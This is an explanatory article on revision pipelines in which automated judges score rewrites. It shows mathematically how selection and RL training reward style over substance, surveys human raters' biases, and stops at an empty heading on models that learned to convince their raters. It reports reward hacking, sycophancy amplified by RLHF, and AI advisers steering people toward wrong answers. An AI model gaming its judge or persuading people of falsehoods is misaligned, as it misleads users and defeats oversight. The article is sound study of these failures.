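# Revision pipelines and the stylistic preferences of automated judges

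## How revision pipelines and automated judges work

A large language model's first answer to a question is often not the best it can give, and developers use revision pipelines to get a better one. In a revision pipeline, a language model rewrites an answer, an automated judge scores the rewrite or compares it with the original, and the developers either show the winner to a user or train a model on it. The judge is usually another language model (an LLM judge) or a reward model, which developers fit to a large set of comparisons so that it gives any answer a single score. These pipelines spread because human feedback is slow and expensive, and automated judging has also reached everyday use. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes the typical deployment as a team that checks one model's output by asking a second model whether it is good.

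Suppose a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. The model drafts an answer saying that air pressure is lower at altitude, so water boils sooner, and that at 3,000 metres it boils at about 80 °C. A second call to a model produces a critique with two points: the figure is wrong, because water at that height boils at about 90 °C, and the draft doesn't explain how pressure affects boiling. The model then rewrites the answer to say that water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air above it, that air pressure falls with height, and that the boiling point at 3,000 metres is therefore about 90 °C. A judge compares the draft with the rewrite and picks the rewrite. The developers can keep the rewrite alone as an answer for a model to imitate, or keep both texts as a preference pair with the rewrite marked as better.

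Here the critique found a real error. The pipeline runs the same steps when the critique finds nothing important and the rewrite only adds a heading, a bulleted list and a closing summary.

An automated judge can play three roles in a revision pipeline. As a critic, it describes what is wrong with an answer, and the reviser works from those comments. As a selector, it decides which answers to keep. As a reward source, it scores each answer, and training changes the model so that the scores rise. One model often fills two or all three of these roles. The role affects how much influence the judge's preferences have. If a critic prefers long answers, that preference affects a rewrite only as far as the reviser follows the critic's advice, whereas a selector with the same preference filters the whole dataset. A reward source acts at every training step, on a model that keeps changing in response.

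### Asking a model to judge

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. One common design asks for a single score. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) have the model add up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised in the manner of an AI assistant, and being expert and engaging with nothing superfluous. The model briefly justifies its total before stating it. The total varies between runs, so Yuan and colleagues average three. The first three points are mostly about content. Organisation and engagement count only towards the last two, which separate good answers from very good ones.

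With a pairwise prompt, the judge instead chooses between two responses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), the judge receives the conversation so far and two candidate responses, A and B, with instructions to consider accuracy, helpfulness, clarity, and tone and style. It returns a sentence or two of reasoning and a verdict of A, B or tie. The order of the responses can sway the verdict, so careful developers swap them. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah (2026) tested two families of small models on short stories and found that training increased the influence of order and length on the judges' verdicts.

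The third design gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the judge marks each criterion as satisfied or not and gives a one-sentence reason. A formula then combines the marks into one reward. A rubric makes the standard visible, but its criteria can still include style. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a model writes five to seven criteria for each question, and the permitted headings are coverage, depth, citation quality, fit to the instructions and "communication quality".

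A reward model works without such a prompt. Its developers collect pairs of answers in which a person or an LLM judge has marked the better one, and they fit a model that gives each answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

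The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. Only differences between scores count, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The data also don't include the reasons for each choice. If the winning answers tend to be both more accurate and longer, the fitted score can depend on either property, since both help to predict the labels.

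### Training on the result

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest use of a pipeline's output. Developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token (a word or part of one) in the answer they kept for each prompt. Training does not use the rejected draft. The model learns to imitate everything in the rewrite, including its headings.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both halves of a preference pair and needs no separate reward model. For each answer it compares two probabilities: the one that the model in training gives to that answer, π, and the one that a frozen copy from before training gives to it, π₀. The logarithm of their ratio, times a constant β, takes the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry loss:

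loss = −log σ( β log[π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π₀(loser)] )

The loss falls whenever the gap between the two terms widens. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the gap can widen in different ways. Both answers may become more probable, with the winner gaining more, or the winner may even become less probable as long as the loser drops further.

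In reinforcement learning the model, which this literature calls the policy, writes new answers during training, a judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version in 2026, samples several answers to the same prompt and measures each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

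A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer's tokens, a negative one lowers it, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Because of the division, four answers with scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 get the same advantages as four with scores of 2, 5, 5 and 8, about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If the answers in a group are equally good in content, a judge's slight preference for a tidier layout can therefore change the policy as much as a large difference in correctness would in another group.

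### Designs from 2022 to 2025

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the company Anthropic, set the pattern for much of the later work. The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts written to draw out harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it named an app that would do it. They then had the same model list the ways its reply was harmful and rewrite the reply to remove them. The new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, and each round used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the "constitution" of the title. No judge picked among the revisions at this stage. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, together with ordinary helpful answers.

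The second stage used selection instead of rewriting. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities that the judging model gave to options A and B as labels, rather than a simple win or loss, so the labels reflected the uncertainty in each choice. They combined these labels with human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

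Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques in the first stage were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. For the larger models, asking for a revision without a critique made little difference to the harmlessness score. Removing harmful content may require little diagnosis of what is wrong with a response.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) dropped training, so it improves individual answers but leaves the model unchanged. One model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, with all earlier drafts and comments in view. The prompts contain worked examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a particular change. The loop ends when the feedback signals that the answer needs no more work, or after four rounds. The method depends on the model recognising what is wrong with its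 answer. On maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the scores hardly moved.

In the self-rewarding design of Yuan and colleagues, one model writes four answers to a prompt and scores each on the five-point scale. The best and worst answers become a preference pair, and the researchers discard ties. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model then repeats the process as both writer and judge. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. In most earlier work the reward model stayed frozen, but here the judge changes along with the policy. The procedure chooses among answers without rewriting any, so its results bear only indirectly on revision.

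D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instead removed the selector. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), takes a draft from the model in training and has a stronger model revise it as little as possible. The revision counts as the winner and the draft as the loser, without any comparison of the two. They reasoned that two independent answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and the model may learn any of those differences. If the reviser copies every part that needs no correction, fewer accidental differences remain. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their combined tokens on average. That was well above the 24% for pairs in which the stronger model wrote its answer from scratch, but only slightly above the 39% for pairs in which a judge chose between two of the model's own drafts.

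*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as critic, reviser and selector in one loop. The model writes feedback on an answer, rewrites the answer, and then grades the old and new versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, with their positions swapped between comparisons. If the new version wins, it becomes the starting point for the next round. The loop stops when the old version wins or after ten rounds. This produces a chain of answers, each preferred to the one before, but Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned only on the last answer in each chain. On a dataset of 78,000 queries, most answers went through only one or two refinements. When Cayir and colleagues repeated the judge's comparisons, its choices were fully consistent for the first rewrite but close to chance for the last, so the decision to stop was nearly random.

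### Pipelines in 2026

The parts are mostly the same in 2026, but developers combine them differently. One change is that written feedback now enters reinforcement learning directly. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, train a model to imitate people, such as fictional characters or pupils who make mistakes in maths. The judge gives each draft a score, which serves as the reward, and a written critique, which the policy reads before writing a second answer. Drafts and rewrites then go into one GRPO group. When a rewrite scores above the group's average, training makes it more probable as a reply to the original prompt without the critique, so that the finished model doesn't need feedback. A further update trains the model to make better use of critiques. No selector discards the bad rewrites, which enter training with low scores.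 *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) includes a variant in which the policy also writes its own critique, and the rewards for the second answers count towards the return for the first.

A critique can be wrong. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model criticise a stronger one, and keeps a critique only if the stronger model's revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The second condition is needed because a vague critique can happen to precede a good revision. The first condition is stricter, but it requires a way to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which open-ended questions rarely offer.

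Rubrics have also partly replaced single scores. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) compares the two as rewards for GRPO. In one version, a fixed judge sees a reference answer and scores each response from 1 to 10. In the other, the same model first turns the reference answer into a rubric, then scores responses against it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge before using it to supply rewards. Several leading models score sample answers against the rubric, and the judge learns to match their median score on each criterion. The median reduces the effect of any one model's errors, but it would not remove a preference that all the models share.

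Rewriting is also used to train commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic makes training data in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Its model Claude drafts the user's prompt, reviews it, and answers it under instructions to follow the company's current constitution. Claude then rereads the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer. This is essentially the 2022 method with a longer text to consult. Most of the benefit came from the last step. Without it, the trained model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose nineteenfold, to 19%. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) moves both the rewriter and the judge into pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large mass of text, and uses the judge to supply rewards.

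### Surface features and substance

Whether a pipeline improves answers depends on what changes between draft and rewrite. The substance of an answer is what it claims and how well it supports those claims: its correctness, relevance, completeness and reasoning. A surface feature, such as length, headings or assertive wording, is one that can change without changing the claims or reasoning. Here is a short answer to the question about mountains in two styles.

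> At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, because the air pressure is lower there.

At 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C because the air pressure is lower there.

Both versions give the reader the same two pieces of information. The heading, the list, the bold type and the word "definitely" are surface features. Changing 90 to 80 in either version would make it false without altering its look.

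Real rewrites tend to change substance and style at once. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. The draft counts two Parisian restaurants in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the count, but it also adds a remark on the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which has no basis in the table and doesn't help answer the question. A judge might prefer this revision for the corrected count or for the grander prose, and the preference pair would be the same in either case.

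The prompts often invite such mixtures. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ask their reviser, in one sentence, for a clearer, more correct and more engaging answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* prompts the model to analyze gaps, inaccuracies or shifts in tone, then explain why the improved version is a better fit, and only then write that version.

Some features are hard to classify as surface or substance. A heading is a surface feature because it changes no claim, but in a guide with twenty steps it helps the reader find the one that went wrong, so a judge has good reason to prefer the guide with headings. The same heading over two sentences about boiling water doesn't help the reader. Confident wording is harder to classify. Adding "definitely" to a settled fact changes only the style, but if the evidence only supports "this may help", deleting "may" changes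 the claim. Rewarding a surface feature is therefore an error only when the feature doesn't help the reader.

When a model trained on judged rewrites wins more comparisons, its answers may be more often correct, more complete and better supported, or it may have mainly learned the length, layout and tone that its judge rewards. A rising score cannot show which has happened, because the score comes from the judge whose preferences are in doubt. Finding out requires a measure of quality that neither the judge nor the training process has had access to, such as a reference answer or a blind human rating.

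## Why selecting rewrites by score can favour style over substance

A judge can give more weight to substance than to style and still select mostly for style, because selection depends only on the differences among the candidates. Rewrites of one answer may differ considerably in length and layout while making nearly the same claims.

Suppose a reviser writes several versions of an answer and the judge scores each one as

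S = a·Q + b·F

Q is the version's substance, F is a surface feature such as length, and a and b are the judge's weights on Q and F. One unit of Q or F is its standard deviation among answers from many different models, which makes the weights comparable. Both are measured relative to the average version of this one answer. Among its versions, Q and F are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and standard deviations σ_Q and σ_F.

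The score then has a variance of a²σ_Q² + b²σ_F². For normal variables, the expected value of one given another lies on a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. The covariance of a·Q with S is a²σ_Q², so

E[a·Q | S] = S × a²σ_Q² / (a²σ_Q² + b²σ_F²)

The share of the score that comes from substance is the same at every score, so it also holds for the winner of best-of-n selection, whatever n is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the same split in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for a reward equal to true quality plus independent noise.

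If a = 1, b = 0.5, σ_Q = 0.2 and σ_F = 1, the judge weights substance twice as heavily as style, but the versions vary five times as much in style. Because the formula squares both ratios, substance accounts for 0.04 / 0.29 of the gain, or about 14%, and style for the other 86%. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of the score is √0.29, or 0.54. With n = 8, the score therefore rises by about 0.77, of which about 0.11 is substance. Selecting from the same eight versions on substance alone would have raised substance by 0.28.

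Preference pairs have the same imbalance. If the judge chooses between two versions, the winner has the better substance in 62% of pairs and more of the surface feature in 88%, so the pairs are a much more consistent guide to style than to correctness.

Selection still improves substance in this example. The score just overstates the improvement about sevenfold.

### From selection to training

Reinforcement learning against a judge usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training objective is the average score minus β·KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The policy that maximises this objective is

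π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β)

where R(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. If Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the objective for any policy π equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term is fixed, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π = π*.

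Ideal training thus reweights the answers the starting model could already give. With β = 1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. The same formula covers DPO. Solving it for R gives β·log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, and the DPO loss uses this log-ratio term in place of the score.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the normal case, the average of each feature shifts by its covariance with the score, divided by β. In the example, Q rises by aσ_Q²/β and F by bσ_F²/β, so substance again supplies 14% of the gain in score. Setting β to 0.38 reproduces the best-of-eight result, with a gain of 0.77 in score and 0.11 in substance. A stronger penalty shrinks both shifts in the same proportion. Style rises more because raising average substance by one unit would require 25 times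 as much divergence as raising style by one unit, since the starting model rarely produces versions with that much substance.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues are consistent with this account. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained policies against smaller models that imitated it. Penalising drift from the starting policy acted like stopping training early. It did not increase the true reward, as scored by the large model, for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

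The argument doesn't need normal distributions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that ideal training changes the average of any trait by its covariance with exp(R/β) among the starting model's answers, divided by the average of exp(R/β). They prove a similar result for best-of-n selection. If a trait is either present or absent, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of starting answers that have it, so a trait that nearly all or nearly none of them have will hardly change. They study agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem applies equally to headings and to correct answers.

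In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) show that under mild optimization, the gain in human-rated quality depends mainly on the covariance of quality with the score, divided by the score's standard deviation. With a correction for curvature, this formula predicted gains on held-out summaries, translations and stories better than simpler estimates did. Real training may achieve less than the formula allows. In a DPO run, the gain, measured with a separate reward model, was about half the ideal one.

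### Repeated rounds and self-judging

Many pipelines run in rounds and measure drift from the latest model rather than the original. The exponents then add up, so k rounds with penalty β reach the same policy as one round with penalty β/k. Several rounds that each stay close to the previous model can therefore end up far from the original.

The mix of substance and style may also change over successive rounds. Once a reviser has fixed the errors it can find, later versions differ less in substance, but the reviser can nearly always add another heading or lengthen the summary. If σ_Q falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the share of substance drops from 14% to 4%. Early rounds should then bring most of the real improvement, and later rounds should raise the score with little effect on a hidden check.

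Collecting new human labels between rounds helps with only part of this problem. Gao and colleagues found that true reward in reinforcement learning followed d·(A − B·log d), where d is the square root of the divergence. Assuming A and B stay constant, they calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a retrained reward model, adds B·d·log k to the true reward. This gain offsets errors that appear when the policy moves away from the reward model's training texts, but it doesn't change A, which includes the loss from the variance split.

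A model that judges its own writing can miss its own mistakes. If it wrongly gives 80 °C as the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres, it is likely to accept that figure as a judge too. Errors shared by author and judge lower a, the judge's effective weight on substance, and halving a cuts the share of substance to 4%, just as halving σ_Q does. The judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In the extreme case, the score is the logarithm of the starting model's probability, and the optimum becomes π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, whether or not it is true.

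Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found something similar when models revised their answers without a judge. Five models and a group of people answered questions, then reconsidered their answers with no new information. When the task was to infer a film reviewer's rating from the review, every model's squared error rose on the second answer, by 5% to 29%, while the people's second answers were closer to the truth. The models' answers appeared to drift towards their default ratings. If a model also gives high scores to its own defaults when judging, self-judging would reinforce the drift, though Tao and colleagues did not test this. A judge from another model family should help with blind spots specific to one family, but not with a preference for formatted text that both families share.

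### A stronger reviser

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed value of 0.2 for σ_Q. A reviser that sometimes fixes serious errors and sometimes misses them produces versions that differ much more in substance. This table keeps the other numbers the same and takes the best of eight versions.

| σ_Q | Gain in score | Part from substance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 4% |
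| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 80% |

Nobody has measured σ_Q for revision pipelines in general, but counts of changed answers give a rough idea. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models that revised their own answers without outside help. In six cases with detailed counts, revision changed whether the answer was correct for between 4% and 32% of questions. The 32% comes from a small model on school maths, where revision corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong. A larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage corrected 122 and made 159 wrong. Although revision lowered that model's average accuracy, selection relies on variation, so a judge able to tell right from wrong could still have used those revisions to improve accuracy.

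When a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the answers it samples for a question are often all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of G answers, each correct with probability p. For eight answers and p = 0.95, that is 66%. A reward for correctness alone gives the model nothing to learn from in those groups, but a judge with stylistic preferences still ranks the answers, and GRPO trains on that ranking.

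If strong revisers make the method work, results on hidden checks should improve most where first drafts are often wrong and the reviser knows more than the author or has outside information, such as search results. They should improve little when a model revises its own answers to questions it already handles well.

### When style and substance go together

Q and F may not be independent. A version with more relevant facts is usually longer, so length can act as a proxy for substance. Ellis Page, a pioneer of essay scoring, distinguished such proxies, which a computer can count, from the traits readers value. If Q and F have a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of eight versions gains 0.21 in substance, nearly twice the original figure. A negative correlation reduces the gain, and below −0.4, selection makes substance worse while the score rises. That could happen if the most confident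 versions are the ones that drop justified caveats.

A useful correlation may also break down under stronger selection. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned, correctly for its training data, that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. If the variables are independent and normal, expected substance always rises with the score. In their experiments, true reward first rose and then fell, so independence and normality can't both have held.

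Selecting by score can favour style over substance when a rare answer has an extreme spurious score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. A judge that puts 60% of its weight on quality and the rest on the spurious score gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer wins. While that answer is rare, the score still correlates positively with quality, and the problem appears only when optimization makes the answer common. In a similar example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), best-of-n selection first raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows.

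*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) identifies when such reversals arise in the additive model. Normally distributed errors only weaken the link between score and goal. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare.

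If surface features stayed positively correlated with scores on hidden checks, both would rise together, even in long training runs. If the correlation breaks down, or the judge scores a few bad answers extremely well, scores on the hidden checks should peak and then fall while the judge's score keeps rising.

### When style is part of quality

The most basic objection is that F may deserve some of its weight, since developers often ask for style to help readers. A revision prompt in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) includes instructions to fix errors, add missing details and leave correct parts alone, but also to make the answer "more structural for understanding". If the added structure does help readers understand, counting only Q undervalues the rewrite.

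Let the value to the reader be Q + c·F, where c is the value of a unit of style. The best of eight in the original example gains 0.11 in Q and 1.32 in F. If c is 0.5, the judge's weight is right and the reader gains the full 0.77. If c is 0.1, the reader gains only 0.24. Style can also have negative value, because padding wastes time or a confident tone misleads. If c is below about −0.08, the reader ends up worse off despite the better substance.

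The value of c also changes with the question and with how much style the text already has. Length is especially hard to assign a value to because it can reflect thoroughness as well as hedging or wordiness, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

If the judge's stylistic preferences match readers' needs, people should find information faster or make fewer mistakes with the restyled answers, and the judge should stop rewarding extra formatting where it no longer helps. Comparing the claims with a reference answer cannot test this because it doesn't measure whether formatting helps readers. Blind human ratings can reflect that benefit, but people may also rate answers higher for polish that doesn't help them.

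## What human raters reward besides content

Reward models and essay-scoring programs learn from human judgements, so features that influence human raters may also influence them. Mo Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, warned that software trained on marked essays could learn the markers' biases. Researchers have studied those biases since at least the 1920s, mostly in the marking of student work. Many of their experiments change one feature of a text but not its content, which helps to separate bias from sound judgement of quality.

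### Length

Longer essays tend to get higher marks, especially when students have little time to write. Les Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compiles figures from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and tests at MIT. Length accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores for essays written in 25 minutes (a correlation of roughly 0.63 to 0.77). The share falls to about 20% when students have an hour and to 10% or less when they have 72 hours. In one set of untimed essays for a first-year psychology course, it was 1.7%.

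Perelman's explanation is that students with 25 minutes and an unfamiliar topic have little to say, so their essays differ mainly in how much they wrote. Students who have more time or know the subject can all fill the expected space. Most assignments outside these tests also set a length. The psychology essays had a 1,250-word limit, which probably kept many of them close to the same length. When length hardly varies, it can't explain much of the variation in marks, even if markers still favor longer essays. The figures also come from different tests, students and markers, so they don't isolate the effect of time.

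A correlation between length and marks doesn't prove that markers are biased, because developing an argument takes words. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They first analysed 2,389 English essays that upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland wrote in 30 minutes. Length still predicted the expert raters' marks after they controlled for the students' proficiency, measured by English grades, reading and listening tests and confidence in their own writing. This is some evidence of bias, but a student who had a lot to say about the set question would write an essay both longer and better than those measures predict.

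In their second study, an experiment, they gave 84 trainee teachers a selection of the same essays, chosen so that length was unrelated to the experts' marks. The trainees tended to undervalue length compared with the experts, whereas a preference for length would have led them to mark the longer essays higher. But the experts may have overvalued length themselves. A long essay would then have needed less substance to earn a given expert mark, and trainees who judged it on substance would have marked it lower, as they did. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons in which length correlated slightly more strongly with experienced raters' marks than with novices', so experience doesn't seem to remove the preference, if it is one.

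Another study in their review, however, suggests that raters were not just rewarding length. In primary-school writing, length had a correlation of 0.62 with marks for meaning and communication but only 0.09 with marks for spelling and grammar. Raters who simply liked long texts would probably have given them higher marks in both categories.

### Presentation

Researchers can vary handwriting, spelling or grammar alone more easily than length, since cutting a text usually removes content. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) pooled the results of 17 papers. In most of them, teachers or trainee teachers marked different versions of the same student text. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations of the marks. The last column shows the percentile to which an essay at the 50th percentile would move if marks are normally distributed.

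| Change to the text | Effects pooled | Average effect | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less legible handwriting | 9 | −0.76 | 22nd |
| More grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 29th |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 32nd |
| More spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 35th |

In most of the handwriting, spelling and grammar experiments, the raters' job was to mark content. When Scannell and Marshall had 66 trainee teachers do this in 1966, for example, ten grammar errors still lowered the marks by about half a standard deviation. But most of these raters had no training in scoring, and many experiments used versions of only one or two essays. The results also varied, and a 1968 experiment found practically no penalty for misspelling 13% of the words.

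The effect of typing appears to depend on what raters expect. Graham and colleagues describe earlier work in which scorers expected typed text to be polished and judged handwritten text more leniently. But in *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (2020), raters gave typed transcripts higher marks than the handwritten originals for both content and style. Human raters therefore did not consistently prefer handwriting, and a model fitted to the earlier marks would not have matched the later raters' marks.

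### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when an impression of one quality influences the judgement of another. Fleckenstein and colleagues describe a study in which good essays with more spelling and grammar errors got lower marks even on criteria that covered only content. In other studies, vocabulary and spelling influenced teachers' marks for grammar. Asking raters to mark each quality separately doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently.

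The first impression can also come from outside the text. In *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, Malouff, Stein and colleagues had 159 lecturers and teaching assistants mark the same piece of writing. Some had first marked a good talk by the student, some a poor one and some none. The writing got higher marks after the good talk. Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 23 analyses of how graders respond to irrelevant information, such as a student's ethnicity, looks, educational difficulties or earlier work. The analyses covered 1,935 graders. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, and no type of information had a significantly larger effect than the others.

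Raters' expectations may matter most when the work is hard to judge. In an experiment described in a research report by the testing organisation ACT, some raters expected good essays and others expected poor ones. High expectations raised marks mainly when the handwriting was difficult to read.

The best-known demonstration of a halo effect is the "Dr. Fox" lecture. In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor, introduced as Dr. Fox, a world expert, give a humorous but meaningless lecture on game theory and physician education. Three audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and administrators rated him very favourably. The researchers concluded that satisfaction with teaching may reflect only an illusion of having learned. But they had no control group and didn't ask the audiences whether they had learned anything.

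In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed university students the original footage and asked whether they had learned anything. They tried many variations, as Kurtz (2014) reported in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*. They dropped the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions and warned some students about the tendency to agree with any statement. The students still rated Dr. Fox favourably, but almost all of them said they had learned nothing. The replication therefore confirmed that the lecture charmed students but contradicted the main conclusion Naftulin and colleagues drew from it.

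The students could tell an enjoyable lecture from an informative one when asked, whereas the teachers in the essay studies let spelling affect their marks for content, possibly because the lecture had almost no content. A specific question may expose a complete lack of substance more reliably than it separates moderately good content from moderately good presentation. Judges of rewrites usually face the second task, which is harder.

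### Complicated wording

Long words can make readers rate a text lower. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took excerpts from six graduate application essays and replaced words with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Seventy-one Stanford undergraduates each read one version and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 to 7, the original excerpts averaged 0.67, those with every third eligible word replaced averaged −0.17, and those with every eligible word replaced averaged −2.1.

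Using a thesaurus to lengthen words can make prose clumsy, so Oppenheimer also replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. In another experiment, 39 students read one of two translations of a passage by Descartes, and those who read the simpler one rated the author 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. Telling students that Descartes was the author had about twice as large an effect.

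Oppenheimer attributes the results to ease of reading. A hard-to-read font lowered ratings of the author's intelligence by 0.48 standard deviations among 51 students. But in an experiment with 27 students, those whose copy was faint from low toner rated the author as more intelligent than those with a clean copy did. Oppenheimer infers that they noticed the irrelevant cause of the difficulty and overcorrected for it.

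These findings are weaker than their fame suggests. Oppenheimer describes the first result as significant at the 5% level, but the test statistic he gives corresponds to a probability of about 9%. A simpler test of the trend across the three versions is significant, with a correlation of −0.24. The result for the sociology abstract is right at the threshold of significance. The readers were all students at one selective university, and Oppenheimer notes that experts might prefer the technical terms of their own field. Still, the experiments don't support the idea that readers reward long words for their own sake.

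### Confident answers

A confident tone may win more trust than long words do, but the evidence for this is less direct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser instructed to defend a particular answer. In the first experiment, with 123 participants, people learned after each conversation whether their final answer was right, and they came to rely more on advisers that had been helpful. Across the experiments with such feedback, helpful advisers persuaded people 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%.

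Without feedback, people couldn't tell an adviser that was always wrong from one that was always right. The wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the right one. Raters who compare chatbot answers are often in a similar position, because no one tells them afterwards which answer was correct.

Jones and colleagues didn't vary the adviser's tone, so they can't tell how much of the adviser's influence came from sounding sure. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. They cite earlier research in which people relied more on human advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy, so people may discount unwarranted confidence if they can notice it.

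Language models are good at arguing for false claims. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 with people who were paid to persuade. It found that both models were better than the people at steering participants to wrong answers, but only Claude was better at steering them to right ones.

### Models that learned to convince their raters

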